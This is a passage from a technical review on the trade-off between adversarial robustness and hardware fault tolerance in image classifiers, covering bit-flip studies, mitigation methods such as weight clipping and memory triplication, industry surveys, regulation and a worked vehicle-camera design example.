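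With ordinary training, 48.3% of the parameters were erratic. The share was 48.6% with sharpness-aware minimization (SAM), a popular method for finding flat regions of the loss, and 47.0% with HERO, a method designed to handle small weight changes. Pranto and colleagues instead penalised the Hessian trace, the sum of the loss's curvature in all directions. This reduced the share to 38.8% with almost the same accuracy.

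SAM may have failed because it did not flatten these networks, rather than because flatness does not help. In a separate comparison on MNIST by Pranto and colleagues, the average Hessian trace, a measure of curvature, was 124 after ordinary training, 134 after SAM and 87 with the new penalty. Only the new penalty clearly lowered the average, and it also reduced the number of erratic parameters. But these averages have standard deviations of 39 to 75, and the Hessian trace depends on the scale of the weights. The comparison tests whether flatness helps against bit flips. It did not include adversarial training, so it does not show whether adversarial training reduces flatness.

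### Weighing the explanations

The explanation based on wider value ranges rests mainly on the larger scaling factors that Fasfous and colleagues measured. Stutz and colleagues provide separate evidence that the range matters. When they quantized an entire image classifier with one range, flipping 0.05% of the weight bits raised its test error from 4.6% to 86.0%. With a separate range for each layer, the error rose only from 4.4% to 5.5%. A range that is far too wide for most of a layer's weights can therefore make bit errors much more damaging.

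But a wider range of weights cannot explain the stuck-at-zero results on MNIST. Researchers could test whether it explains the bit-flip results by simulating errors that are a fixed fraction of the typical weight in each layer. If adversarially trained networks then failed no more often than ordinary ones, the wider range would be the likely cause of their sensitivity to bit flips.

Uneven reliance on a few weights could explain both kinds of fault, since losing an important weight does damage in any number format. The best evidence that relying on more weights helps comes from weight clipping, which caps the size of every weight during training. Large differences between class scores lower the training loss, and a network with capped weights can produce them only by adding up contributions from many weights. In the networks of Stutz and colleagues, clipping made the weights up to five times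 smaller and left fewer at zero, but prediction confidence stayed similar. In an experiment in *Bit Error Robustness for Energy-Efficient DNN Accelerators*, clipping cut the test error from 30.6% to 9.8% with 1% of the bits wrong.

Adversarial training may have the opposite effect. Robust networks tend to be less confident, so they may have less need to combine many weights. This is speculative, and the wide spread of weights that Duddu and colleagues found supports it only weakly. A direct test would set weights to zero one at a time in an adversarially trained network and an ordinary one. If a small share of the weights accounted for most of the damage in the first network but not in the second, uneven reliance on weights would be the best explanation.

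A network whose loss rises quickly when its weights change is fragile by definition, so sharp loss partly restates the problem. It is a useful explanation if it predicts when the fragility appears. Stutz, Hein and Schiele found that the loss on altered images became sharper once robust overfitting began, about 40% of the way through training. If this sharpness causes failures, networks saved before that point should tolerate faults better than the same networks at the end of training. Adversarial weight perturbation flattens the loss but also makes the weights in deeper layers smaller. Testing it alone would be less informative, because an improvement could come from either the flatter loss or the narrower range of weights.

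If small output margins cause the fragility, adversarially trained and normally trained networks should fail equally often on images where their margins are similar. Margins are unlikely to be the whole explanation on analog hardware, because Tao and colleagues found that adversarially trained networks had larger relative errors even before the final scores were computed.

The capacity explanation has the least support. Yu and colleagues showed that training for large weight changes can reduce robustness to altered inputs, but they did not vary network size in that experiment, and difficulty in training would explain the result equally well. They also trained their networks to tolerate both kinds of change, whereas ordinary adversarial training alters only the inputs. It could still use up spare weights that would otherwise provide redundancy. If so, the difference in fault tolerance between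 ordinary and adversarially trained networks should shrink as both become larger. In the accelerator experiment, the difference was larger for ResNet-56 than for ResNet-20, but two networks of different depths are too few to rule the explanation out. A better test would be to train one architecture at several widths, with the same data and tuned settings at each width.

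## Can one network withstand both attacks and faults, and at what price?

Engineers can make a network much more tolerant of hardware faults with some extra training and a loss of about one percentage point of clean accuracy. However, researchers have mostly tested these methods on networks trained without adversarial examples. The closest attempt to train for both threats improved resistance to both, but it used a substitute for adversarial training, and some of its gain in fault tolerance probably came from protected memory. Memory protection works regardless of how a network was trained, and it usually takes up less space than the wider layers that designers choose for robustness.

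### Training for both, one stage at a time

Soltan Mohammadi, Nazari and colleagues (2026), in *RESQ*, started from ordinarily trained image classifiers and put them through three stages.

The first stage, feature-consistency training, makes a network give nearly the same scores for an image and for a coarser copy of it. To make the copy, the method adds a little random noise to each pixel and then sets the lowest k bits to zero. With k = 4, for example, a pixel of 107 might become 109 after the noise and 96 after the lowest four bits are gone. The training loss is:

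classification loss + λ × ‖scores for the image − scores for the coarse copy‖²

Small adversarial changes mostly affect the lowest bits of a pixel, so a network that ignores those bits should be harder to mislead. Training a network to ignore them requires one extra copy of each image, whereas PGD requires a series of attack steps.

The second stage trains the network to tolerate bit flips in its weights by flipping random bits and penalising any change in the output. To preserve the resistance to attacks gained in the first stage, the method freezes the layers that had the largest gradients near the end of that stage. In ResNet-18, these were mostly the early layers. Training injects faults only into the unfrozen layers, so the network gets no training on faults in the frozen ones.

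The third stage converts the weights to unsigned integers and searches for a bit width that meets set targets for accuracy and fault tolerance. It then stores the top bit or bits of every weight three times and takes a majority vote when reading them.

The table gives clean accuracy after each stage. GTSRB is a collection of German traffic signs.

| Network and data | Original | Feature consistency | Fault-aware fine-tuning | Quantized |
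|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 92.8% | 92.1% | 91.3% | 91.7% |
| VGG-11, CIFAR-10 | 90.4% | 90.1% | 89.3% | 89.8% |
| EfficientNet-B0, GTSRB | 99.9% | 99.7% | 99.1% | 96.4% |
| Swin-Tiny, CIFAR-100 | 85.3% | 81.4% | 78.2% | 73.1% |

The two older convolutional networks lost about one point or less. Swin-Tiny, the only transformer, lost 12 points, 7 of them before quantization.

Soltan Mohammadi and colleagues compared the fault tolerance of ResNet-18 between stages of training. Feature-consistency training, which targets small input changes, made the network more fragile under bit flips than the original. Fault-aware fine-tuning then recovered much of the loss. They conclude that it restored fault tolerance, but they describe the recovery as incomplete when discussing this comparison. The fine-tuning also improved accuracy under fast gradient sign method attacks. Lammie and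 colleagues similarly found, in work on analog chips, that training with noisy weights made a network harder to attack.

In most cases, the finished networks withstood bit flips much better than quantized versions of the originals. Each network was tested at its own set of three fault rates, which went up to 1% of bits for ResNet-18 and 0.5% for Swin-Tiny. The table gives accuracy under faults.

| Network | Version | Lowest rate | Middle rate | Highest rate |
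|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | Original | 79.1% | 18.9% | 10.0% |
| ResNet-18 | Finished | 91.5% | 90.6% | 74.7% |
| VGG-11 | Original | 89.8% | 49.2% | 10.0% |
| VGG-11 | Finished | 91.2% | 50.0% | 14.0% |
| EfficientNet-B0 | Original | 89.1% | 87.3% | 86.2% |
| EfficientNet-B0 | Finished | 96.2% | 95.6% | 93.7% |
| Swin-Tiny | Original | 71.9% | 65.9% | 44.5% |
| Swin-Tiny | Finished | 72.6% | 68.6% | 62.5% |

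Fault tolerance improved greatly for ResNet-18 and very little for VGG-11. At ResNet-18's middle fault rate, the difference was almost 72 points. The abstract gives the maximum improvement as 12.47%, but that is only the difference at ResNet-18's lowest fault rate.

### How much of the gain comes from training?

The comparison cannot separate the effect of training from the effect of triplicated bits, because only the finished networks had protected memory. Suppose that every stored bit flips with a probability of 1%. The vote gives the wrong value only if at least two of the three copies flip:

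3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³ ≈ 0.03%

Triplication alone therefore makes an error in a protected bit about 34 times less likely. Testing the original network with the same protection would have shown how much the training added. Soltan Mohammadi and colleagues do not report the final bit width, the number of triplicated bits or the extra memory.

The comparison between stages is better evidence, since it does not involve triplication. It shows that making a network less sensitive to small input changes can make it more sensitive to weight errors. But the coarse copies are not adversarial examples, because nothing searches for the most harmful change, so the result is only indirect evidence about adversarial training. It also comes from only one architecture.

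The attack results are also hard to interpret. With PGD and a budget of 0.1, accuracy rose from 12.7% for the original ResNet-18 to 31.0% for the finished one. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, this budget is about 25 on the usual scale of 0 to 255. In the accelerator experiment of Fasfous and colleagues, an ordinary ResNet-20 had a robust accuracy of only 1.0% with a budget of 2 on that scale. The original ResNet-18 kept 12.7% under a far larger budget, which suggests that the attack was weak. For EfficientNet-B0 and Swin-Tiny, the budgets were 0.001 and 0.0005. On the same assumption, these are less than a third of one pixel level, too small a change for an ordinary 8-bit image to store. Swin-Tiny's accuracy under PGD still fell slightly, from 28.0% to 27.5%.

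The published clean accuracies also conflict. In the results by stage, ResNet-18 has 92.82% at the start and 91.69% at the end, but in the attack results the finished network has 92.82% and the quantized original 91.69%. For VGG-11 and EfficientNet-B0 too, the finished network's accuracy in one table is the quantized original's in the other. A labelling error seems likely. Until someone resolves it, the claim that the method does not sacrifice clean accuracy is doubtful even for the convolutional networks.

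### Quantization that limits the damage

Stutz and colleagues studied memory run at reduced voltage, which saves energy but makes bit errors far more common. If a network can tolerate errors in 1% of its bits, its on-chip memory can use about 30% less energy, which can offset some of the overhead of making the network fault tolerant.

They began with the conversion to integers. Giving each layer its own range improves greatly on using one range for the whole network. *Bit Error Robustness for Energy-Efficient DNN Accelerators*, an earlier version of the same work, tests three further changes by adding them one at a time. The table gives the test error on CIFAR-10 with 8-bit weights.

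| Quantization | No flips | 0.5% of bits flipped |
|---|---|---|
| Symmetric range for each layer | 4.4% | 24.8% |
| Range from the layer's lowest to its highest weight | 4.4% | 40.8% |
| The same range with unsigned integers | 4.4% | 17.0% |
| Rounding to the nearest integer instead of cutting off the fraction | 4.3% | 11.3% |

Fitting the range more closely made the network less tolerant of faults at this rate, even though it reduced the size of one integer step. Stutz and colleagues attribute this to the top bit, which no longer matches the sign of the weight. With 4-bit weights and 0.5% of bits flipped, rounding reduced the test error from 90.4% to 7.7%.

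These changes require no extra memory and barely affect clean accuracy. They also show that a comparison of training methods could easily mislead, because a difference in how two networks' weights are rounded could outweigh any effect of adversarial training.

The networks in these tests used group normalization, which normalizes each image separately, because batch normalization was consistently less tolerant of bit errors. Fasfous and colleagues found that removing batch normalization made a network more fragile, but they did not try replacing it with another kind of normalization.

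### Why weight clipping helps

Weight clipping caps the size of every weight during training and adds almost no computation. The last column of the table from *Bit Error Robustness for Energy-Efficient DNN Accelerators* gives results with label smoothing added, which trains the network to give the correct class a probability of 90% instead of 100%. All figures are test errors with 8-bit weights.

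| Largest weight allowed | No flips | 1% of bits flipped | 1% flipped, label smoothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| No limit | 4.3% | 32.1% | – |
| 0.15 | 4.4% | 13.1% | 29.4% |
| 0.1 | 4.8% | 8.9% | 10.6% |
| 0.05 | 5.4% | 7.2% | 7.3% |
| 0.025 | 7.1% | 8.2% | – |

A limit of 0.15 cut the error under faults by more than half and lowered clean accuracy by only 0.1 points. The tightest limit was too strict because it kept the network from reaching high confidence.

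Clipping the weights helps the network withstand bit flips because it forces the network to spread its computation over more weights. Clipping also narrows each layer's range, which makes each flip smaller, but this cannot be the whole reason, since flipping the top bit still moves a weight by half the layer's range, however narrow that range is.

Suppose a unit has ten weights, each multiplying an activation of 1, and must produce an output of 1. Without a limit on weight size, one weight could be 1 and the others 0. The range would then run from −1 to 1, so flipping the top bit of any weight would change the output by about 1, as much as the whole output. With a limit of 0.1, all ten weights have to be 0.1 and the range runs from −0.1 to 0.1. The same flip still changes the weight by the same share of the range, but it changes the output by only about 0.1, a tenth of the total.

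The label-smoothing results support this explanation. A network with capped weights needs many of them to reach high confidence. When label smoothing removed that need, much of the benefit of clipping at 0.15 disappeared, although the cap was the same.

Range alone therefore predicts fault tolerance poorly, and the larger scaling factors that Fasfous and colleagues measured after adversarial training do not on their own explain the extra failures. This may also be why stronger weight decay shrank those factors without closing most of the gap. Weight decay penalises all large weights but does not prevent a few from dominating.

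But label smoothing also reduces the top class's lead over the others, so the same disturbance changes more predictions. Lower confidence could therefore explain part of the result, even if the network uses its weights in the same way. Adversarially trained networks also tend to be less confident, so clipping at 0.15 might do little for them. The results at 0.05 are more encouraging, since label smoothing made almost no difference there.

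The main experiments on clipping and bit flips used ordinary networks. In the study of flat minima described earlier, adversarial training included clipping, which was associated with higher robust accuracy and a flatter loss. That study changed the weights with random noise rather than bit flips, so its results are encouraging but do not show whether clipping would help an adversarially trained network on faulty memory.

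### Training with random bit errors

Training can also expose a network to faults. For each batch, Stutz and colleagues calculate one gradient with the correct weights and another after flipping random bits in the quantized weights. They combine the two gradients to update the correct weights, which they keep in floating point. They introduce the flips only once the loss has fallen below a set level, because flips from the start can prevent the network from learning.

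The table compares test errors from *Bit Error Robustness for Energy-Efficient DNN Accelerators*. The clipped networks have a clipping limit of 0.1, and the last one was trained with 1% of its bits flipped.

| Method, 8-bit weights | No flips | 0.5% flipped | 1% flipped | 1.5% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robust quantization | 4.3% | 11.3% | 32.1% | 68.7% |
| With clipping | 4.8% | 7.0% | 8.9% | 12.2% |
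| With clipping and random bit errors | 4.9% | 6.4% | 7.4% | 8.7% |

Clipping provides most of the gain at lower fault rates. Training with bit errors becomes more useful as faults become more common. Using both lowers clean accuracy by 0.6 points.

When 1% of its bits were flipped, the network that combined all three methods still classified 92.6% of images correctly, without any triplicated bits. The finished ResNet-18 of Soltan Mohammadi and colleagues was 74.7% accurate at the same rate. The comparison is rough because the architectures differ, but it suggests that quantization and training can provide much of the protection that redundant memory does.

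The bit flips have to vary during training. A network that always trained with the same pattern, covering 2.5% of its bits, had a test error of 7.9% with that pattern. When only some of those same bits were wrong, at a rate of 1%, the error rose to 14.1%, because the network had learned to rely on the particular faults. Even with clipping, training on a fixed pattern gave a test error of 61.6% on new random patterns with 2.5% of bits flipped.

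Networks trained on random bit flips also tolerated error patterns measured on two real memory chips. On one of them, errors clustered along columns and more often turned 0 into 1 than the reverse. A network trained with 1.5% random errors and a clipping limit of 0.05 had a test error of 9.0% on that chip when about 1.08% of the chip's bits were wrong.

Networks can also be trained on bit flips chosen to do harm, which Stutz and colleagues searched for with an adapted version of PGD. This reduced test error from over 90% to 26.2% under attacks of up to 320 chosen flips. Training with only clipping and random flips also gave surprisingly good protection against the same attack. Both results concern changes to a network's weights rather than to its input images.

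Adding random bit errors to ordinary training increases the number of passes per batch from one to two. Adding them to ten-step PGD would increase it from eleven to twelve, or about 9%, if the gradient with bit errors were computed on the images PGD had already altered. This is close to the overhead of adversarial weight perturbation. A stricter version would attack the images again after flipping the bits and take 22 passes. Bit errors could also reduce accuracy more than they do in ordinary training. Yu and colleagues found that large weight changes during adversarial training significantly reduced robust accuracy.

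### Penalising a steep loss

Hessian-aware training, the curvature penalty of Pranto and colleagues, also reduced the share of erratic parameters, where a single flip does serious damage, in networks larger than the one described earlier:

| Network and data | Ordinary training | Hessian-aware training |
|---|---|---|
| LeNet, MNIST | 46.6% | 34.6% |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 40.1% | 33.6% |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 43.4% | 36.6% |
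| DeiT-Tiny, ImageNet | 43.7% | 36.8% |

An attacker also needed more chosen bit flips to reduce a ResNet-50 to guessing, 29 instead of 11. But about a third of the parameters remained erratic, so this method alone leaves a network highly vulnerable.

It also requires the most training computation of the methods considered here. An epoch for the CIFAR-10 network took 342 seconds instead of 36, more than nine times as long. For ResNet-50, penalising only the curvature of the last layer cut the overhead to about 19%. Clean accuracy rose by about one point for ResNet-18 and fell by about one point for ResNet-50.

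These experiments used 32-bit floating-point weights. Eight-bit integers have no exponent bits to flip, so the benefit may differ on accelerators that use them. None of the networks was trained on adversarial examples.

### Capping activations

Faults in arithmetic often corrupt many activations at once. In *Transient-Fault-Aware Design and Training to Enhance DNNs Reliability with Zero-Overhead*, Cavagnero, dos Santos and colleagues (2022) changed a ResNet-44 in three ways to deal with such faults. They replaced ReLU with ReLU6, which also caps values at 6. They moved this activation function ahead of batch normalization, so that it removes extreme values before they can distort the normalization. During training, they corrupted blocks of values in a random layer's output for three-quarters of the images in each batch.

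Fernandes dos Santos, Cavagnero and colleagues later compared several combinations in *Improving Deep Neural Network Reliability via Transient-Fault-Aware Design and Training* (2025). The table shows how many percentage points of accuracy each network lost under simulated faults.

| Version | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| Original ResNet-44 | 18.2 | 16.4 |
| ReLU6 | 10.6 | 13.6 |
| ReLU6 and faults in training | 9.4 | 11.8 |
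| ReLU6 and new layer order | 7.7 | 10.5 |
| All three | 5.9 | 7.5 |

The changes to the architecture helped more than training with faults did. Corrupting single values during training brought no improvement, and corrupting only blocks worked as well as corrupting a mixture of single values, lines and blocks.

The drawbacks were small. On CIFAR-10, clean accuracy fell from 92.2% to 91.3%, and training took about 70 minutes instead of 50. The network was no slower in use.

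Fernandes dos Santos and colleagues also added a filter for invalid numbers and tested the result on real graphics processors in a neutron beam, which is much better evidence than software faults alone. When they injected faults into individual instructions, the full set of changes reduced the share of faults that caused a wrong prediction on CIFAR-10 from 10.65% to 0.10%, a factor of about 106. The improvement was smaller in the beam. On an older processor, errors that changed a prediction became about 72% less frequent. On a newer one, the original network had only 1.19 times as many such errors as the hardened one with error-correcting memory turned off, and 2.7 times as many with it turned on.

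The filter also increased the network's exposure to hardware errors. On the newer processor, it used 16.4% more registers, and without error correction, errors that left the prediction unchanged became 34.5% more frequent. The hardened network had more errors but was less likely to change its prediction because of them.

Neither study used adversarially trained networks. Capping activations would be natural to try on them, because it directly limits the wide activation ranges that Fasfous and colleagues blamed. If activations cannot exceed 6, an 8-bit layer that stores them needs a scaling factor of at most 6/127, or about 0.047. But the cap might make adversarial training less effective, and only an experiment with both attacks and faults could rule that out.

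### Protecting memory instead

Hardware protection does not depend on what the network has learned. Standard error-correcting code adds 12.5% to memory use, while the in-place version by Guan and colleagues adds none.

Triplication needs two extra copies of every protected bit:

memory overhead = 2 × protected bits / bits per weight

Protecting one bit of an 8-bit weight therefore costs 2/8, or 25%, and protecting two costs 4/8, or 50%. Protecting all eight costs 200%.

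The top bits are worth much more protection than the rest because flipping a bit changes a weight by twice as much as flipping the one below it, which makes the squared error four times as large. If all eight bits are equally likely to flip, the top one accounts for 75% of the average squared error and the top two for 94%. Triplicating only the top two removes almost all of this error and needs a quarter as many extra bits as triplicating all eight.

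Error-correcting code is still the better choice against rare particle strikes, since it needs half as many extra bits as triplicating one bit in every eight, and it also corrects errors in the other seven. But at a very high error rate, such as 1% of bits, 13.5% of 64-bit words contain two or more errors, which the usual code cannot correct. A vote among three copies still gives the right value for 99.97% of the protected bits. Triplication therefore makes most sense for memory run at very low voltage, where errors are frequent, and ordinary memory rarely needs it.

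In the beam tests by Fernandes dos Santos and colleagues, error correction produced a 57.5% reduction in errors that left the original network's prediction unchanged, but crashes and reboots became about three times as frequent. One reason is that the processor stops a program when it detects a double bit flip it cannot correct. A program crash is usually safer than a wrong answer that nobody notices, but a vehicle must still be able to cope when its software stops.

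Protecting selected bits can also be more effective than a computationally demanding change in training. In the two MNIST networks of Pranto and colleagues, over 90% of the damaging flips were in the highest exponent bit. Storing three copies of that bit would correct any single flip among them and add 6.25% (2/32) to the memory for 32-bit weights. Hessian-aware training reduced the number of erratic parameters in these networks by only 20% and 26%.

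Hessian-aware training can work together with RADAR, an existing defence that stores checksums for groups of weights so that the system can detect changes and limit the damage. In one test, 15 bit flips cut the accuracy of a ResNet-20 from 90.1% to 18.0%. RADAR alone brought accuracy back to 81.1%, and adding Hessian-aware training raised that to 88.2%.

### Protection or a wider network?

Protecting a moderately sized robust network can take much less memory than using the largest one. The table applies these overheads to the WideResNet-82-8 from the scaling study by Bartoldson and colleagues and compares it with their best network. All weights have 8 bits, and the last column assumes that one stored bit flips.

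| Network and protection | Memory for weights | Robust accuracy | Largest error in a weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| WideResNet-82-8, none | 79 MB | 71.6% | Half the range |
| WideResNet-82-8, error-correcting code | 89 MB | 71.6% | None |
| WideResNet-82-8, top bit triplicated | 99 MB | 71.6% | A quarter of the range |
| WideResNet-82-8, top two bits triplicated | 119 MB | 71.6% | An eighth of the range |
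| WideResNet-82-8, all bits triplicated | 237 MB | 71.6% | None |
| WideResNet-94-16, none | 365 MB | 73.7% | Half the range |

Even with every bit stored three times, the smaller network takes up 35% less memory than the unprotected larger one, but its robust accuracy is about two points lower. The accuracies are for the original networks, before conversion to 8 bits.

Protecting one bit takes 25% more memory, and protecting two takes 50%. Because the number of weights grows with roughly the square of the width, the same memory could instead make the layers about 12% or 22% wider. In the experiments of Wu and colleagues, doubling the width from 5 to 10 added only about one point of robust accuracy with tuned training, so these smaller increases would probably add less. If memory faults are a concern, protection is likely to be the better use of the memory.

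This comparison covers only stored weights. Reading and voting on extra bits also takes energy and chip area, and neither error-correcting code nor triplicated weights can correct a fault that occurs later, in the arithmetic. Fasfous and colleagues injected faults of this kind by flipping bits in numbers just before multiplication. Running the whole network three times and comparing the answers would catch most such faults, but it triples the computation for every image. Clipping, capped activations and training with faults are therefore most valuable where the arithmetic is unprotected, which is also where adversarially trained networks most need testing.

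## How have engineers weighed these costs in deployed systems?

Companies have published very little about how they weigh resistance to attacks against tolerance of hardware faults. The main studies of industry practice cover only attacks, and none of the findings below involves a deployed system whose engineers compared the two. In the most detailed study, only one of 21 practitioners had implemented any defence against attacks. Regulators and standards bodies now ask for both attack resistance and fault tolerance, but leave manufacturers to decide how to achieve them.

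### What practitioners do about attacks

For *Security is not my field, I’m a stats guy* (2023), Mink, Kaur and colleagues interviewed 21 data scientists and data engineers about attacks on machine-learning models. Nearly half were unfamiliar with the subject. Only one had implemented a defence, only one had tested a model against attacks before release, and none monitored their models for attacks afterwards.

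One reason the practitioners gave was that projects were too short to learn about defences and build them. One practitioner put the cost of a specialist team at millions of dollars a year. Another thought customers would accept lower accuracy if an attack could ruin the project, but a third said a bank would not, because it would lose money. Many would have looked for a ready-made defence in the software they already used, but none knew of one. Some said nobody in their company was responsible for protecting models.

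These interviews are better evidence about ordinary business software than about vehicles. Mink and colleagues recruited through a freelancing platform and do not claim that their sample is representative. Many participants forecast sales or prices, and none listed driving or robotics as their field. Only one participant, a defence contractor, recalled being assigned a task that took attacks into account.

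Other studies had similar findings. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2020) reports interviews with a developer and a security specialist at each of 28 organizations. According to Mink and colleagues, most of the organizations lacked tools to protect their models, although the sample leaned towards companies that take security seriously. For *Machine Learning Security in Industry* (2022), Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues surveyed 139 practitioners and found that the number of defences depended on whether an organization had faced threats or expected to become a target.

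Some companies may use defences without thinking of them as security. In *Mental Models of Adversarial Machine Learning* (2021), a measure against attacks on models came up in eight of 15 interviews, often as a routine part of the software that prepares data and trains the model. Asking companies about their security measures could therefore miss some adversarial training.

The newest survey, *Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia* (Kakkad, Chung and colleagues, 2026), covered only 12 professionals, some recruited through a 2023 conference. About two-thirds expected security practices to affect a model's accuracy more than its speed or overall performance. Of the eight who had worked with neural networks, two chose altered inputs as the best description of the likely attack. Five chose poisoned training data, which adversarial training would not address.

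These figures show why practitioners do without defences in general, and two of the reasons, lower accuracy and extra work, clearly apply to adversarial training. None of the figures measures the share of companies that use it.

### What NIST says about the costs

In its taxonomy of attacks and defences, the US standards institute NIST (2025) lists adversarial training as one of three approaches that have held up against strong attacks. The other two are randomized smoothing, which classifies many noisy copies of an input and takes the most common answer, and formal verification, which uses mathematical proof to check whether any permitted alteration changes the answer. NIST names the two drawbacks of adversarial training already described, lower clean accuracy and more computation during training.

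Adversarial training may require too much computation to be practical for models that take several kinds of input. If a model takes images, sound and text, an attacker could alter seven combinations of them: each kind alone, any of the three pairs, or all three together. NIST describes adversarial training as widely used for models with a single kind of input. This seems to conflict with the interviews, but NIST does not say how much of that use is in research rather than products.

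Adversarial training doesn't always reduce accuracy. In *One Detector Fits All* (2025), it made a detector of malicious software packages much harder to evade without changing its performance on the ordinary test set. But the detector uses XGBoost, which combines decision trees, so the result is weak evidence about neural networks.

NIST's section on trade-offs covers accuracy, robustness to attacks, fairness, explainability and privacy, but not tolerance of hardware faults. NIST advises organizations to measure these properties together and discard any design if another is better on one property and no worse on the rest. Organizations then have to choose among the remaining designs based on how they will use the system. Engineers could extend this method to hardware faults by adding failure rate as another property. They should measure every property on the 8-bit version they intend to deploy,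 because NIST warns that lower precision can weaken robustness to attacks.

Real attackers often use methods that adversarial training does not target. NIST cites a study of a commercial phishing-page detector that passed 4,600 uncertain cases to security analysts. Researchers found 100 adversarial examples among these cases. The attackers had cropped, masked or blurred images instead of calculating small changes to each pixel. NIST also reports more than 80,000 attempts in the second half of 2020 to fool the face-recognition service ID.me with masks, deepfakes or other people's images. A company facing such attacks has good reason to doubt that PGD training with a small perturbation budget would help.

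*You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023) recommends looking beyond the model by changing the surrounding system and having a manager judge which risks are acceptable. The phishing detector already worked partly this way, since people reviewed the cases it classified with low confidence. The paper offers advice but does not show how many companies follow it.

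### Rules that ask for both properties

Article 15 of the EU AI Act covers both hardware faults and adversarial examples. It requires high-risk AI systems to be "as resilient as possible regarding errors, faults or inconsistencies", and lists redundancy, such as backup or fail-safe plans, as one way to achieve this. It also requires protection against attackers, including measures against adversarial examples where appropriate. Providers must declare their system's accuracy in its instructions.

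The article sets no minimum robust accuracy and no maximum failure rate. It also gives no rule for cases where a measure against attacks makes a system less tolerant of faults. Instead, the Act gives the European Commission the task of encouraging benchmarks and measurement methods. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) compares the article's terms with those of machine-learning research, partly to help the people who will write these benchmarks and the accompanying standards.

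These duties do not apply yet. The European Parliament and Council of the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI*, an amending regulation of 8 July 2026, postponed them. According to "EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force" (*The National Law Review*, July 2026), they will apply from 2 December 2027 to uses that the Act itself lists as high-risk, such as recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that EU safety law already regulates.

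The Act leaves cars to the EU's vehicle-approval laws, but requires the Commission to take the Act's high-risk requirements into account when it writes new rules under those laws. Article 15 therefore affects a car's camera network only indirectly.

ISO 26262 is the main standard for hardware failures in cars. It grades hazards from A to D by how severe the harm could be, how often the situation arises and how well a driver could control it. At level D, the strictest, dangerous random hardware failures should occur less than once per 100 million hours of operation, which is 10 FIT. A fleet of a million cars, each driven for an hour a day, would then have at most about 3.7 such failures a year.

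The 10 FIT target covers all the hardware in a safety function, from the camera to the brakes, so a network's memory can account for only a small part of it. The target counts only failures that could make the function unsafe, so a flipped bit that changes one frame's label may not count if the car corrects itself on the next frame. The target also doesn't help with attacks, because they aren't random and a failure rate can't describe them.

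The specification ISO/PAS 8800 (ISO, 2024) covers three causes of unsafe behaviour by AI in series-production road vehicles: inadequate outputs, systematic errors, and random hardware errors. UL Solutions, a certification company, describes it as an extension of ISO 26262 and of ISO 21448, which deals with hazards that arise when nothing has broken. A carmaker that follows the specification therefore has to consider both wrong classifications and hardware errors for the same network. A separate standard, ISO/SAE 21434, covers deliberate attacks, so one team may still assess adversarial examples while another assesses flipped bits.

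### A worked decision: a vehicle camera

Suppose a carmaker has 100 MB of memory for a camera network. It allows faults in that memory to cause 1 FIT of dangerous failures, a tenth of the level D target. It is choosing between three designs:

- a wide, adversarially trained network with 96 MB of weights and no memory protection;
- a compressed, adversarially trained network with 48 MB of weights and 6 MB of error-correcting code;
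- an ordinary network and a separate network that checks its inputs for signs of an attack, with 50 MB of weights in total and no memory protection.

The numbers in this example are illustrative, except for the raw rate of 15 FIT per megabit from the estimate above. An uncorrected bit flip has a 0.01% chance of causing a dangerous failure in the ordinary design and a 0.02% chance in the adversarially trained ones. This doubling is close to the average difference that Fasfous and colleagues measured for ResNet-56, though at far higher fault rates. The error-correcting code corrects 99% of bit flips.

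| Design | Memory | Upsets per billion hours | Uncorrected upsets | Dangerous failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wide robust network | 96 MB | 11,520 | 11,520 | 2.3 FIT |
| Compressed robust network with error correction | 54 MB | 6,480 | 65 | 0.013 FIT |
| Ordinary network with input checks | 50 MB | 6,000 | 6,000 | 0.6 FIT |

The wide network exceeds the failure budget, and with error-correcting code it would need 108 MB of memory, more than the carmaker has. Its size alone rules it out. Even if adversarial training had not made it more sensitive to hardware faults, its failure rate would still be 1.15 FIT.

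The other two designs meet the budget, so the choice between them depends on their error rates. Suppose the compressed network is wrong on 14% of ordinary frames and 33% of attacked ones, while the ordinary network is wrong on 5% of ordinary frames and on every attacked frame that the checks miss. When the checks catch an attack, the car relies on its other sensors and makes no error.

| Design | Errors, ordinary frames | Errors, attacked frames |
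|---|---|---|
| Compressed robust network | 14% | 33% |
| Ordinary network, checks catch 90% of attacks | 5% | 10% |
| Ordinary network, checks catch 30% of attacks | 5% | 70% |

If the checks catch 90% of attacks, the ordinary network is better in both columns. It is no longer better on attacked frames if they catch less than 67%, which could easily happen when an attacker knows about the checks. NIST reports that two researchers bypassed ten methods of detecting adversarial examples, and that detecting such examples is in theory as hard as classifying them correctly. Catching 90% of known attacks is therefore weak evidence that the checks would stop an attacker who designs around them.

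Even with checks that catch only 30%, the ordinary network makes fewer errors overall unless about one frame in five is under attack. If one frame in 10,000 is, the robust network is the better choice only if an error under attack does at least 2,400 times as much harm as an ordinary one:

0.0001 × (0.70 − 0.33) × relative harm = 0.9999 × (0.14 − 0.05)

A ratio that high is possible. An isolated wrong frame usually does no damage because the next one corrects it, but an attacker can choose a dangerous moment and keep the altered object in view. The carmaker's estimate of how often attacks occur and how much harm they do therefore matters more here than the difference in fault tolerance.

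Several other assumptions could also change the choice:

- **Memory protection.** With the in-place error correction of Guan and colleagues, the wide network would have about 0.02 FIT and fit within 100 MB. If it also made fewer errors than the compressed network, it would be the better robust design. But the retraining that this method requires might reduce robust accuracy.
- **Faults in arithmetic.** Error-correcting memory does nothing about these. If they cause 0.6 FIT in the ordinary network and twice as much in the compressed robust one, the robust network has 1.2 FIT. A limit of 1 FIT for arithmetic faults would then rule it out. This is where greater sensitivity to faults could decide the matter.
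- **False alarms.** At 30 frames per second, a check that wrongly flags 1% of ordinary frames raises 18 false alarms a minute. The carmaker would have to make the check less strict, and it would then miss more attacks.
- **The kind of attack.** The 33% error rate holds only for alterations similar to those used in training. Stickers on a road sign change a few pixels by a large amount, and training against small changes to every pixel may not help with them.

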